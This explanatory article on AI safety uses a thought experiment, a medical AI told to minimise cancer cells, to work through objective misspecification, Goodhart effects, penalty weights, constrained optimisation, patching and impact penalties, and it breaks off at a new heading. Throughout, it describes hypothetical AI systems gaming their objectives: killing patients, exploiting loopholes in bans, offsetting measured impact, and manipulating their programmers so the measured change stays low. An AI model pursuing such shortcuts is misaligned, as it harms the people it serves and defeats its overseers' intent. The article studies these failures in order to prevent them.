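# Telling a medical AI to reduce cancer cells: why killing the patient satisfies the goal, and how designers try to rule it out

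## The cancer example and the ideas it rests on

The cancer example is a thought experiment from AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. A hospital tells an AI system to reduce the number of cancer cells in a patient as far as it can. The designers expect it to look for a drug or an operation. But destroying the patient's body would also meet the instruction, and would remove more cancer cells than most treatments do. The system could choose this without malice or a bug in its code, because the designers gave it the wrong goal.

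Four terms describe what goes wrong. An *objective* is the quantity that designers build or tell a system to maximize or minimize, here the number of cancer cells in the patient's body. That number is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want, which is a longer and better life for the patient and is much harder to measure. A *side effect* is a change that the objective does not mention and the designer would not have wanted, such as heart damage from a drug that works well on the tumour. A *harmful shortcut* is an action that satisfies the objective as written but defeats its purpose. The drug that damages the heart still works by attacking the cancer, whereas the shortcut eliminates the cancer cells by killing the patient.

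### Six treatment plans

Suppose the system can choose among six plans for one patient. The numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy and are not clinical data.

| Plan | What the system does | Cancer cells left after treatment | Chance that the patient is alive after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No treatment | 10^10 (ten billion) | 20% |
| B | Standard chemotherapy | 10^7 (ten million) | 70% |
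| C | Very intensive chemotherapy | 10^5 (a hundred thousand) | 50% |
| D | A new selective drug, the intended cure | 100 | 95% |
| E | Dissolve the patient | 0 | 0% |
| F | Remove every organ that could carry the cancer and keep the remainder on life support | 0 | 100% (the remainder counts as alive) |

A system that minimises cancer cells picks the available plan p with the smallest N(p), the number of cancer cells the plan leaves. It ignores the table's last column. If it can carry out only A, B, C and D, it picks D, and the patient very probably lives. If it can also carry out E, it picks E instead, because E leaves 0 cancer cells and D leaves 100. The objective is the same in both cases, so the change in choice comes entirely from the wider range of actions.

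By any human standard this is a terrible trade. Plan D already removes all but one hundred-millionth of the tumour. Plan E removes the last hundred cells and gives up 95 percentage points of survival for them. (F ties with E at zero, and a system that looks at nothing but the count has no reason to prefer one to the other.)

Someone who tested the system before E became possible would have seen little to worry about. Among A to D, the plans that leave fewer cancer cells mostly keep more patients alive. Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from 1 when two orderings agree completely to −1 when one reverses the other, is 0.8 between fewness of cells and survival. The only exception is C, which leaves a hundredth as many cells as B but kills more patients, and this does no harm because the system would choose D anyway. Adding E lowers the correlation to −0.1. Researchers call this a Goodhart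 effect, after the economist Charles Goodhart. A proxy tracks the goal well enough until somebody optimises it hard, and then the relationship breaks. This is the extremal type, in which the proxy reaches a value that nobody saw while the correlation was forming, under very different conditions.

A better drug would not solve the problem. If D could clear every cell, D and E would tie, and the system might choose either. But a system that plans ahead has to work with expected numbers, and a drug that fails in one patient in a million still leaves an expected count slightly above zero. Dissolving the patient leaves exactly zero. Since no medical cure is certain to work, E scores better on this objective than any of them.

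The time of the count also matters, and the table sets it at the end of treatment. If the doctors counted years later, plan A would usually reach zero too, because tumour cells die soon after the body that feeds them. Waiting would then be a harmful shortcut that takes little effort.

### Friendly AI and what the instruction leaves out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, coined the technical term *Friendly AI* for powerful AI whose goals are reliably good for people, and for the attempt to specify such goals. He wanted designers to build in concern for people from the start and to expect mistakes in their own designs. He worried that an AI indifferent to people could still harm them because it might have a use for the atoms in their bodies.

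People have called the death of the cancer patient the standard failure of Friendly AI. The instruction covers only the number of cancer cells, which the patient cares about because it affects whether she can live, think clearly, be free of serious pain and go home. Hospitals do not have to tell surgeons that the patient should survive the operation, so nobody thinks to include that in the instruction to the AI.

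In ordinary practice such omissions do little damage. Sometimes the missing quantity improves along with the stated one, as survival mostly does when tumours shrink. Sometimes it hardly changes, because nobody on the ward would think of using acid. A strong optimiser, meaning a system that searches well among many possible actions for the one with the best score, removes both protections. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has explained that if a system optimises a function of n variables and its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. Those other variables don't affect its score, so it will ruin one of them for even a small improvement in the stated quantity. In the cancer example k is 1, because the objective depends only on the number of cancer cells, and the patient's survival is among the variables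 left out.

This is why the same instruction can be harmless in one machine and deadly in another. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) argue in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* that an AI that is not very powerful will probably try to cure a person's cancer as its makers intend, by looking for compounds that attack cancer cells and spare healthy ones. The goal becomes problematic when the AI is very powerful. The usual remedy, they write, is to add safety components to the goal, beginning with a ban on killing anyone. A more powerful AI needs a longer list, which eventually has to cover imprisonment and the loss of happiness or free will. They describe Friendly AI as roughly the attempt to write that list in as much detail as possible. Armstrong's own collection of proposals, *New(ish) AI control ideas*, starts from a similar conviction that anyone who wants a system to behave nicely has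 to define "nicely" and build it in explicitly, because no other feature of the design will produce it automatically.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this result *perverse instantiation*, meaning that a superintelligent system satisfies the criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who defined it. In one of his examples, a machine with the goal of making people smile could reach it by fixing their facial muscles in position. A perverse instantiation is a harmful shortcut taken by a very capable system. The broader term, "harmful shortcut", is useful because less capable systems can also take actions that score well and do harm.

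It is harder to tell how capable a system must be before it finds the shortcut. In the table the danger begins between D and E, which a reader can see because all six plans are listed with both columns filled in. A real designer has no such table. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can locate this breaking point in advance, and concludes that general-purpose AI needs a limit on how far it optimises. The paper also names two sources of the gap between what developers intend and what a model ends up pursuing. One is misspecification, where the stated objective is wrong, and the other is estimation error, where the model learns the objective inaccurately. The cancer example involves only misspecification, because the machine has learned its stated objective accurately. Estimation error would be a further problem.

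*Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* distinguishes two versions of the claim that optimising a misspecified goal leads to human extinction. The weaker version is that every misspecified goal becomes dangerous at some amount of optimisation power, which may differ from goal to goal. The stronger version is that a single amount of power is dangerous for all of them. The six plans in the cancer example establish neither version. They show only that one badly specified goal becomes deadly to a single patient once a particular action is available.

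### Versions of the example

Several versions are in circulation, and they differ in what the machine is after and in who gets hurt.

Armstrong and Levinstein observe that a machine told to cure someone's cancer could meet that goal by killing the patient and leaving none of her cells intact. They make a stronger claim about the field's most famous example, "make paperclips", which in a naive version requires taking over the Earth's resources because more resources always mean more paperclips. A goal that only requires an absence of cancer can have many solutions, and the patient's death is one of them. Under the cell count in the table, however, killing the patient is required rather than merely allowed, because D leaves a hundred cancer cells and E leaves none.

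Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, extended the example from one patient to all of humanity. In his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), a machine told to cure cancer starts a nuclear war, because if there were no people there would be no cancer. Judged only by the number of cases, this works better than any drug, since drugs take years to develop and then fail in some patients. One reader doubted the example in a comment titled *Is the “cure cancer goal ends up as a nuke humanity action” hypothesis valid?* The reader pictured meanings as points in a space, with "cure cancer" close to saving lives and very far from nuclear war, and suggested cutting the machine's reward steeply as an action moves away from the meaning of the goal. Another reader replied that the early warnings assumed a machine that learns only by reinforcement, that is, by trial and reward, without first learning any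 language. This second reader did not dismiss the warnings, since developers still use reinforcement and it still generalises in unwanted ways. But the reply shows that the example assumes the machine will pursue the quantity in its instructions, whatever it may know about what people meant by them.

*Stuart Russell's Cancer Cure Thought Experiment*, a post on the blog of the software company MindStudio, retells Russell's story of an AI that is told to cure cancer and might experiment on millions of people because that is the fastest path to a cure. Here the objective is a discovery. The AI may really find the drug, and so achieve its stated purpose, but harm the people it experiments on. If it needed more patients than hospitals could supply, it might even give healthy people tumours, which would increase the number of cancer cells in the world. A rule against killing people to lower the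 cell count would not rule out this plan.

In the surgical version of the example, an AI has seen records of surgeons cutting out tumours, with each operation scored by roughly how many cancerous cells remained. It can copy the surgeons with a scalpel, use a laser that does the job much better, or dissolve the patient in acid. Acid gets the best score. The laser and the acid both improve on the human score, and neither appears in the records. A designer who forbids everything unfamiliar therefore rules out both, and is left with a machine that can do about as well as the best surgeons it has watched. The same problem arises with D and E in the table, because the intended cure is a new drug.

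Armstrong's post *AI, cure this fake person's fake cancer!* gives the machine only a simulated patient to treat, and predicts that the machine will at first probably just kill the patient through some hole in the definition of "alive and not having cancer". The same problem arises outside medicine. In *Goal completion*, an AI has to take a passenger by rocket to a space station, and its stated reward is −1 for every turn of the journey. The strongest acceleration gets the rocket there soonest but kills the passenger, and the stated reward, like N(p), has no term for death.

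### Harm to the patient and harm to the rest of the world

Plan E kills one person and changes nothing outside the room. Other plans spare the patient but harm the world outside. Taylor et al. (2016) imagine a machine that looks for a cure for Parkinson's disease by multiplying robotic laboratories, which run fast, efficient experiments but badly damage the biosphere. The patients might benefit greatly, at least for a while. In Alexander's version, the machine harms both the patient and the world outside. In Russell's, it harms other people by using them as experimental subjects.

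The difference matters because designers want the machine to change the patient's body but leave the rest of the world mostly alone. A general rule against large changes at least helps with the second aim, and Armstrong and Levinstein propose subtracting a penalty for such changes from the machine's score. But a cure is itself a large change to the patient's body, so a rule that simply discouraged change would count against D as well as E. A condition on her health, such as "She must be alive and well in a year", excludes E but does not limit what the machine does with the laboratories.

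A single death can also look very small compared with the whole world. Without treatment, this patient has a four in five chance of dying within the year, so a world where the machine has dissolved her may differ little from one where nobody switched it on.

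## Writing the missing conditions into the goal

The simplest response to plan E is to put the patient's survival into the objective. An oncologist can name most of what a cancer treatment might damage, such as the heart, the kidneys, the immune system and the ability to think clearly, and hospital staff can check each of these with a blood test, a scan or a conversation. A designer can require that the patient be alive in a year without having a complete theory of human welfare. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) concede that a designer who foresees that a cleaning robot might knock over a vase can give it a negative reward for doing so. Even an incomplete list helps, since a condition on survival alone can rule out plan E.

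Designers can add the condition as a term in a weighted sum, or as a limit that the system must not cross however much it would gain.

### A weight on survival

A weighted version of the objective gives each plan p the score

score(p) = −log10(N(p) + 1) + w × survival(p)

N(p) is still the number of cancer cells left, survival runs from 0 to 1, and the designer chooses the weight w. Adding 1 to the count keeps the logarithm defined when no cells remain. The logarithm adds one point for every tenfold reduction in the tumour, so w is the number of tenfold reductions the designer would give up to turn certain death into certain survival.

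Plan E scores 0 at every weight because it leaves no cancer cells and no living patient. Plan D scores −2.004 + 0.95w, so it beats E once w exceeds 2.004/0.95, or about 2.1.

| Plan | Score at w = 0 | Score at w = 5 | Score at w = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10.0 | −9.0 | −7.6 |
| B | −7.0 | −3.5 | 1.4 |
| C | −5.0 | −2.5 | 1.0 |
| D | −2.0 | 2.7 | 9.4 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 5.0 | 12.0 |

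If we leave F aside for now, a weight of 5 is enough for patients who can take the new drug, because D beats E comfortably. If a patient is allergic to the drug, D is unavailable and the best remaining medical plan is C, which scores −2.5 at w = 5. The system then goes back to dissolving the patient, which scores 0. For this patient, the weight has to exceed 10. A designer who tuned w only on patients who could take the drug would have no warning of this.

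*Position* (2025), a paper on penalties in deep learning, explains why such weights are hard to set. A weight has no meaning on its own, because it only sets the exchange rate between quantities that may have different units. Its effect on the outcome is often nonlinear, and a weight that works for one problem rarely works for another. If there are several conditions, the designer also has to choose all the weights together.

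### A limit on the risk of death

The alternative is to state the limit directly, for example that the patient's risk of dying within the year must not exceed 10%. The standard mathematical form is the *constrained Markov decision process*. A Markov decision process is a model of step-by-step choice in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action taken. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit the constrained version to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. With a single limit, the problem is to find the policy π (a rule for choosing actions) that solves

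maximise J(π) = E[Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t)] subject to J_c(π) = E[Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ d

At each step t the system is in state s_t, takes action a_t, earns a reward r and incurs a cost c. E is the expected value, and d is the limit on the total expected cost. A discount factor γ below 1 makes later steps count for less. In the cancer example the reward is −log10(N + 1) at the end of treatment, the cost is 1 if the patient dies within the year, and d is 0.10. Here γ should equal 1, because a lower value would make a late death count for less than an early one.

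Algorithms usually solve the problem by turning the limit back into a penalty, with a weight λ that they adjust as they go:

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π, of J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

This λ is the *Lagrange multiplier*, which Kushwaha and colleagues describe as the price of violating the limit. After each round the algorithm adds α(J_c − d) to λ, where α is a step size, so λ rises while the system exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below it. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still states the problem in this form.

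With plans A to E and a step size of 1, the penalty per unit of risk starts at 0, and the algorithm picks E, whose risk of death exceeds the limit by 0.9. The penalty rises to 0.9, then 1.8, then 2.7, where the algorithm switches to D, the drug. The drug's 5% risk is below the limit, so the penalty falls by 0.05 a round, and once it is below 2.1 the algorithm picks E again.

The penalty keeps returning to 2.1 because the highest-scoring policy under a limit on *average* risk deliberately kills some patients. D uses only half of the 10% allowance. A system that may choose at random can use the other half by giving the drug to eighteen patients in nineteen and dissolving the nineteenth. The average risk of death is then exactly 10%, and the average score is better than if everyone had received the drug. The mathematics is correct. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that the best policy for a constrained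 process may have to mix actions at random to land exactly on its limits.

The remedy is to apply the limit to each patient separately. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and requires a safety condition to hold at every time step. Kushwaha and colleagues sketch a treatment planner of this kind, which caps each dose, bounds the probability of death and rejects any action that breaks either rule. A ban on all risk would exclude D along with everything else a hospital does, so the bound has to be above zero, say 10%. But a 10% bound leaves the allergic patient with no permitted plan, because A, B and C all carry a higher risk. The textbook formulation assumes that some policy meets the limits, which a hospital cannot take for granted. A bound of 40% would serve both patients, since it permits D for the patient who can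 take the drug and B for the allergic patient.

A designer could also have found a weight that serves both patients, such as 12. The advantage of the limit is that a doctor can understand it and argue with it, because it is in the same units as the outcome. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, recommend limits for similar reasons. They argue that designing a reward by hand takes several iterations and can lead to reward hacking, and they let the multipliers set the weights automatically. They tested the approach on control tasks relevant to video-game characters, not medical ones. How much such limits reduce performance is a separate question that has to be tested.

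### Plan F and the nearest unblocked strategy

Plan F gets around both forms because what remains of the patient on life support counts as alive. It scores w and the intended cure scores −2.004 + 0.95w, so F scores higher at every positive weight. Raising the weight widens F's lead, which is 2.004 + 0.05w. Under a hard limit, F passes at any threshold because its recorded risk of death is zero. The multiplier then also falls towards zero, which designers would normally take to mean that keeping patients alive did not limit how much cancer the AI could remove.

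If the designers require that the patient be conscious, the system might keep her brain awake on the same machines. If they require that she be able to speak, it might attach a voice synthesiser. Any plan that leaves no cancer cells beats D if its chance of counting as alive exceeds 0.95 − 2.004/w, which is 78% at w = 12. No weight raises this threshold above 95%, so the outcome depends on how well the designers have defined "alive".

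Yudkowsky calls this pattern the *nearest unblocked strategy*. When designers forbid the best-scoring action, the next best is often a similar one that the wording of the ban just fails to cover. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this with an AI whose goal is human happiness. As the AI becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so its programmers add a penalty of 100 points for doing that. It switches to cocaine, and after they penalise the known drugs, it looks for a new one. They forbid it to drug people by force, so it plans to pay humans to do so, and later to advertise heroin to volunteers. The programmers block that too, and the problem seems solved until the AI is too capable for them to edit. Then it finds that it could alter human brains to produce their own opiates.

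The story depends on three conditions. The system must choose actions by their consequences, so that whatever made the forbidden action attractive also makes similar actions attractive. There must be too many similar actions for anyone to list. And the designers must lack an exact test of what they value. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square needs no further bans to support it, because anyone can check that no other square serves the same purpose. Chess is too large to check in that way, but a chess program needs no patches because it has an exact definition of a win.

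A ward has the first two features if the system is capable enough, and the third because "alive and well" has no exact test. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, adds that a patch closes one route to a high score while the system keeps maximising the same quantity. He concludes that it is unwise to build a system that searches for bad outcomes, even when its designers expect it to find none. The objection that added restrictions encourage an AI to hack them is common enough that *New(ish) AI control ideas* lists it among stock replies to safety proposals.

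A reader of Armstrong's post *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* recalled a real case involving Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to hold some ships back as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders and swapped them with damaged ships from the front line. The tournament directors changed the rules to slow down the swap. By Lenat's account, the new rules created more loopholes than they closed, including one that favored a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it would not slow the fleet. This is only one round of patching in a game, as told by the program's maker, but the directors were specifically trying to stop the program from exploiting loopholes.

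Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to Yudkowsky that he accepted most of the argument but drew a different lesson. Maximising an explicit quantity and then excluding bad solutions with ad hoc penalties seemed "totally doomed" to him, so he did not expect reasonable people to build such systems. He saw the heroin story as a reason to abandon that kind of design, and as weaker evidence about AI in general. Yudkowsky suspected that other designs would also turn out to maximise something.

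### A theorem about incomplete objectives

A story about patches cannot show that every incomplete list fails, but *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a result of that kind for a simplified world, with necessary and sufficient conditions for failure.

In this model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better. The attributes draw on a shared resource, so they cannot all increase without limit. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function that increases with every attribute. Each attribute also has a minimum value, b_i. The designer gives the robot an objective that increases with some of the attributes but leaves out at least one, and the robot maximizes this objective. For a patient, the attributes might be freedom from cancer, strength and clear thinking, and the shared resource might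 be how much treatment her body can take.

The easier of the two main results on over-optimisation is that if the robot settles at some final state, every attribute omitted from its objective has reached its minimum. If one had not, the robot could reduce that attribute a little, use the freed resource to raise one that the objective includes, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

That alone does not make the outcome bad, because the floor might be tolerable. The stronger theorem applies to any level of welfare u, however low. It requires that the possible states with welfare of at least u form a compact set, which roughly means that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or leaves welfare below u. The proof has four steps.

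1. Because the set is compact, it contains a state s* where the robot's objective is as high as it gets without welfare dropping below u.
2. From s*, lower one omitted attribute and use the freed resource to raise an attribute that the objective mentions. If the floor of the omitted attribute is low enough, the new state is possible.
3. The robot's objective is strictly higher in the new state, because it ignores the loss and registers the gain.
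4. A robot that pushes its objective to the limit must therefore leave the set, and welfare ends up below u.

For example, under some technical conditions on U and C, compactness holds when every attribute has diminishing returns, meaning that the welfare gained per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

The theorem applies even if the objective omits only one attribute out of a thousand, so a long list of attributes isn't necessarily nearly as good as a complete one. But the theorem sets no time by which welfare must fall. In the paper's example of a website that ranks content by advertising revenue and quality of engagement, users' overall welfare rises at first and falls only later, as the system reduces diversity and community well-being. A longer list might delay the fall for as long as anyone uses the system.

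Dropping an assumption changes the result. If the set is not compact, a robot can pursue at least one incomplete objective without limit while welfare keeps returning to an acceptable level. If the omitted attributes have high floors, the robot can do only limited harm. If the robot must hold every omitted attribute constant, then with a suitable objective, every increase in its score also benefits the person. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that it is hard to make a robot protect a large and unknown set of things. Designers have tried to do this by penalizing robots for changing the world.

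The designer could also revise the objective as the robot works. If the robot may waste resources, the worst case is so bad that it is safest to switch the robot off immediately. If it never wastes them, the designer can pick the attributes where each unit of resource currently adds the most welfare, let the robot improve them a little, and then choose again. Welfare rises at every step as long as the designer checks often enough that the robot changes little between checks. A doctor who reviews the treatment every morning does something similar, but a daily review is too slow if the robot can kill the patient before the next one.

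The model does not fit the cancer example exactly, because the attributes in the proof can always rise a little further at the expense of another, whereas a cell count stops at zero. If a drug reliably killed every cancer cell, there would be nothing left to gain from harming the patient, and the second step of the proof would fail. The step still holds for plan D, or any other cure that can fail.

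### Letting the system fill in the gaps

If people cannot list every condition, the system might be able to infer the rest. Armstrong suggests showing it several patches, such as bans on breaking white vases and blue vases, and having it infer that it should not break any vases. A reader objected that nobody would write such narrow patches, and that a child scolded by his grandfather for breaking a white vase does not conclude that he may break the others. Armstrong answered that the vases were only an illustration. His larger question is whether a system could extend a set of ordinary patches to something as different as a ban on imprisoning small children.

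His posts on *Goal completion* describe a related idea, in which the system receives part of the goal and infers the rest from human behaviour. In the rocket example, the stated reward is −1 a turn. The true reward also includes a penalty of 10 whenever the rocket accelerates or brakes by 2, which is uncomfortable, and 1,000 if it does so by 3, which kills the passenger. The system observes expert pilots, who accelerate by 1 for half the trip and brake by 1 for the other half. It can calculate that accelerating by 3 would be faster but would kill the passenger. Since the experts never do this, the system should infer that the passenger's death carries a penalty.

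The model also includes a pair of dice on the windshield, which fly off if the rocket overshoots the station. In every demonstration the passenger stays alive and the dice stay attached. Part of the problem Armstrong sets is to work out that only the passenger's survival matters.

A second *Goal completion* post proposes a method in which the reward is a weighted sum of features, R = v1φ1 + v2φ2 + …, where each φ describes a property of the state or the action. The designer supplies some of the weights. The system computes the best policy for the terms it has and compares it with what the experts do. On a trip of 36 squares, with accelerations of 3 excluded, the best policy for the known terms takes nine turns, but the experts take twelve. The system searches a short list of candidate features for the one that best explains the difference, here "accelerates or brakes by 2", adds it and computes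 again. It stops when its behaviour matches the experts'. The list has to be short because a separate feature for every combination of state and action would fit the demonstrations perfectly but could go badly wrong anywhere else.

The method cannot learn how much worse death is than discomfort, because the experts avoid both. Armstrong suggests adding extreme examples, such as a pilot who might accept discomfort, but not death, to rush medical supplies to the station. The system could also ask people whether they care about a feature it has guessed.

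In the ward example, goal completion would probably rule out E and F, but it might also rule out the new drug, since none of the three appears in the surgeons' records. One reader imagined the system asking whether an apparent penalty was real or "just a lack of creativity on the part of the experts". Another described pilots who spend ten turns on a paper checklist before they start, a habit the system might copy for no reason. Armstrong replied that the system first had to copy accurately, and that separating noise from performance was the next step. Learning the missing terms from people requires a theory of how people choose, including how they make mistakes.

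A correct list of conditions can still give them the wrong weights. Armstrong notes that on very long journeys the best policy under his "true" reward is to accelerate by 3 throughout, because the time saved outweighs the single penalty of 1,000 for the passenger's death. With his numbers, this happens at about 1.4 million squares. One reader proposed a penalty for every turn that the passenger is dead, but Armstrong did not want a system to keep being penalised for an accidental death. Rewarding the rocket for each turn that the passenger is alive and still travelling would be worse, since it could keep collecting reward by never arriving.

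### Covering only what the system can do

The best reply to all this is that a list only needs to cover the harms within the system's reach. A program limited to plans A to D picks the drug even without a weight on survival. If the drug is unavailable, a survival weight above 10 makes the program choose B. One condition is enough because somebody can check all four plans. Arbital's similar advice is to limit a system to strategies that people have actively approved, rather than allow everything conceivable except what is on a list of bans.

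This reply holds for many systems that a hospital might want, but it is easy to underestimate a system's reach. A program that sets ten drugs at ten dose levels each has ten billion combinations to choose from each day, and some of them are lethal. Nobody can inspect them one by one, although limits on doses and known interactions would remove most of the danger. Soares describes a stranger case, an experiment by Bird and Layzell (2002) in which a search algorithm had to design an oscillating circuit. The algorithm used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. The designers had not listed radio reception among the circuit's capabilities.

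A system has the most scope to affect the world beyond the patient when its task is to discover a treatment. Soares considers a system that must find a process for eliminating cancer cells "without causing harm to the human", a condition he says is already hard to specify. Like any condition on the patient's health, it protects only her, so the system could still steal resources or kidnap test subjects. Taylor et al. consider the catch-all condition that the system should find a cure without doing anything drastic, and report that naive attempts to formalise such a condition usually reward unintended behaviour.

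## Penalising change to the world

Designers can tell the system to do its task while changing the rest of the world as little as possible, instead of listing harms to avoid. To do this, they subtract an *impact penalty* from the objective. The penalty grows with the change the system causes.

Arbital's *Low impact* explains why penalising change might be easier than listing harms. Which changes count as harm depends on many details of what people value, so a list of harms has no simple pattern for a system to learn. "Cause fewer side effects" might have such a pattern, and it would also cover things that the system becomes able to affect only later. According to the article, nobody has yet stated that pattern precisely, and most of its length is spent on attempts that fail.

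### The low-impact formula

Armstrong and Levinstein give the system the utility function

U = u − μR

Here u scores the task, R measures how much the system changes the world, and μ is the number of points subtracted from u for each unit of change. They want u to have an upper bound that the system can nearly reach without much difficulty, since otherwise a big enough gain in u could outweigh any amount of damage. R has no upper bound. The earlier cell score, −log10(N + 1), can serve as u, since it cannot exceed 0 and plan D comes within about two points of 0.

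To measure change, designers need a *baseline*, a course of events to compare with. Armstrong and Levinstein choose the world in which nobody succeeds in switching the AI on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine that the start signal runs along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X means that the signal gets through, and ¬X means that the gas blocks it. The AI has low impact if the world given X looks much like the world given ¬X. They would also seal the AI in a box, mainly so that nobody outside can tell whether it is running. Any visible difference between the two worlds then comes from the AI's decisions, not its mere existence.

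Taken literally, no action has low impact, because every movement shifts particles and the differences spread. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe each possible world by a long list of variables and treat two worlds as the same if all the values agree, which they call coarse-graining. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V_w is the list of values in world w, one possible measure is

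R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

The AI's impact is the largest difference it makes to the probability of any combination of values for a list of millions or billions of variables. Nobody has to measure the variables, because the AI uses its own estimates, and they can describe things nobody cares about, such as Jupiter's moon Io. The idea is that an AI could not seize power without disturbing some of them.

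Working with probabilities also avoids penalising an AI for accidents. Suppose an AI makes breakfast for a fickle voter on the day of a very close election, and its choice to serve apricots instead of biscuits decides the result. The effect is enormous, but the AI could not have predicted it, so it should count as small.

They sketch other measures as well. One checks whether learning that the AI was on would change the expected value of any of a wide range of utility functions. Another is based on how large a random sample of the future's records an ideal observer would need to detect that the AI had been running. (As printed, that quantity rises as the AI gets harder to detect, so a penalty would have to reverse it.)

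Such variables do little to protect the patient, because the air in Dhaka and share prices in Shanghai stay about the same whether she dies or is cured. If R is about equal for D and E, E wins by its two points, so the list has to include variables that describe her.

### The six plans under the penalty

Suppose R is the change in her chance of surviving the year, up or down, compared with plan A.

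| Plan | u | R | U at μ = 10 | U at μ = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10.0 | 0 | −10.0 | −10.0 |
| B | −7.0 | 0.50 | −12.0 | −37.0 |
| C | −5.0 | 0.30 | −8.0 | −23.0 |
| D | −2.0 | 0.75 | −9.5 | −47.0 |
| E | 0 | 0.20 | −2.0 | −12.0 |
| F | 0 | 0.80 | −8.0 | −48.0 |

The system chooses E when μ is below 50 and A when it is above. It never chooses D, whatever the value of μ, because E leaves fewer cancer cells and changes the patient's chance of survival by 20 percentage points instead of 75. She would probably have died without treatment, so this measure penalises killing her less than curing her.

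Armstrong and Levinstein warn of a similar problem. A natural way to set μ is to start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. They point out that the designers might take a million steps through the range of inaction and then, on the next step, skip the safe range and land in the dangerous one. In some cases, they add, there may be no safe range. The table shows such a case, since the system goes straight from leaving the patient untreated to dissolving her as μ falls past 50.

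Removing options E and F does not fully fix the penalty. The system then picks D when μ is below about 6.7, C when μ is between about 6.7 and 16.7, and A above that. Very intensive chemotherapy kills more patients than standard chemotherapy, but the system picks it because it leaves survival closer to what it would have been anyway. A designer who raised μ out of caution would therefore make the treatment worse.

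A system in charge of a whole ward could avoid the penalty by treating some patients and killing others. Of every nineteen untreated patients, an average of 3.8 survive the year. If the system gave the new drug to four of the nineteen and dissolved the other fifteen, an average of 3.8 would still survive. The survival rate would be unchanged, so R would be 0 and no value of μ would discourage the plan. The plan's average task score is −0.4, compared with −10 for leaving everyone untreated.

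This is *offsetting*, which means undoing the wanted results of a task to bring the measured impact back down. Arbital gives a global example in which an AI told to cure cancer with minimum impact tracks the world's death rate and, after the cure, kills enough people to hold the rate constant.

### Chaos, stasis and the consequences people want

Several other difficulties in Arbital's article come from taking "change" literally. Weather is chaotic, so anything the system does, even switching a transistor, eventually rearranges the atmosphere. If the measure counts this, every action receives the same maximum penalty. The penalty then has no influence on what the system chooses, and wouldn't discourage it from steering a hurricane.

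Testing could easily miss this. An early version with a crude model of the world would behave cautiously because it would find that its actions affect only a few things. A more capable version would discover that everything affects everything and stop being cautious. The obvious fix is to count only foreseeable effects, but Arbital warns that this might permit a system to release poison as long as it did not know who would get hurt.

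A system can also lower its measured impact by controlling the parts of the world that its actions would otherwise change. It might edit its programmers so that they behave as they would have if it had stayed idle, or build a weather-control machine so that its later actions no longer disturb the weather. Armstrong was the first to notice a related problem with backup systems. If a second AI would do the same job whenever the first did nothing, each can calculate that its own actions make almost no difference. On a ward with a backup, the first system could dissolve the patient without penalty because the second would have dissolved her anyway.

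A penalty on change also penalises changes that people want. After a cure for cancer, patients notice that they are well, hospitals lose income and the population grows. If designers exempt everything that follows from success, they also exempt the effects of a cure that copies itself and consumes the biosphere. Arbital discusses a rule that exempts only the consequences that most ways of doing the task would share. The rule would exempt patients feeling better, which almost any cure would cause, but not the loss of the biosphere, which very few would. But when a system shuts down a nuclear power station, people would want it to err on the side of releasing no radioactivity, even if most ways of shutting the station down would release some. Sorting good consequences from bad ones directly would work, but it requires the detailed knowledge of human values that a general penalty was supposed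 to make unnecessary.

These objections do not rule out a more modest use of the measure. The system could rank a plan's consequences by size and show them to its operators, who then decide whether to proceed. If the measure registers physical changes to the patient's body, dissolving the body would rank near the top, and any doctor would reject the plan.

Armstrong and Levinstein propose their own ways to allow wanted effects. One is to exempt the content of the AI's message from the penalty. The penalty still closes other routes of influence, but the message remains as dangerous as before. Another is to make the exemption depend on success. The designers promise that if the advice was good, they will announce this after a year, and they require low impact *given that announcement*. The AI's impact is then measured against a world in which it was off and things went well by luck.

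This helps plan D in the cancer example. One untreated patient in five survives the year, so the lucky world is not especially rare, and the patient's survival no longer makes plan D look like a large change. But plan E incurs no clear penalty either. If she is dead, the announcement never comes and the formula has nothing to compare, so E keeps its two-point lead.

Armstrong and Levinstein's most elaborate scheme splits the work between two AIs. In their example, a laser could deflect an approaching asteroid, and each AI supplies one of the laser's two coordinates while assuming the other AI is off. Each calculates that the laser will miss, so giving the correct coordinate seems to change very little. Both therefore give correct coordinates, and the laser deflects the asteroid. The scheme fails if the AIs can move around and see each other. Armstrong and Levinstein also concede that many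 low-impact AIs might have a large combined impact, and that people who patch such problems one at a time may run out of objections before the design is safe.

### Moving the baseline

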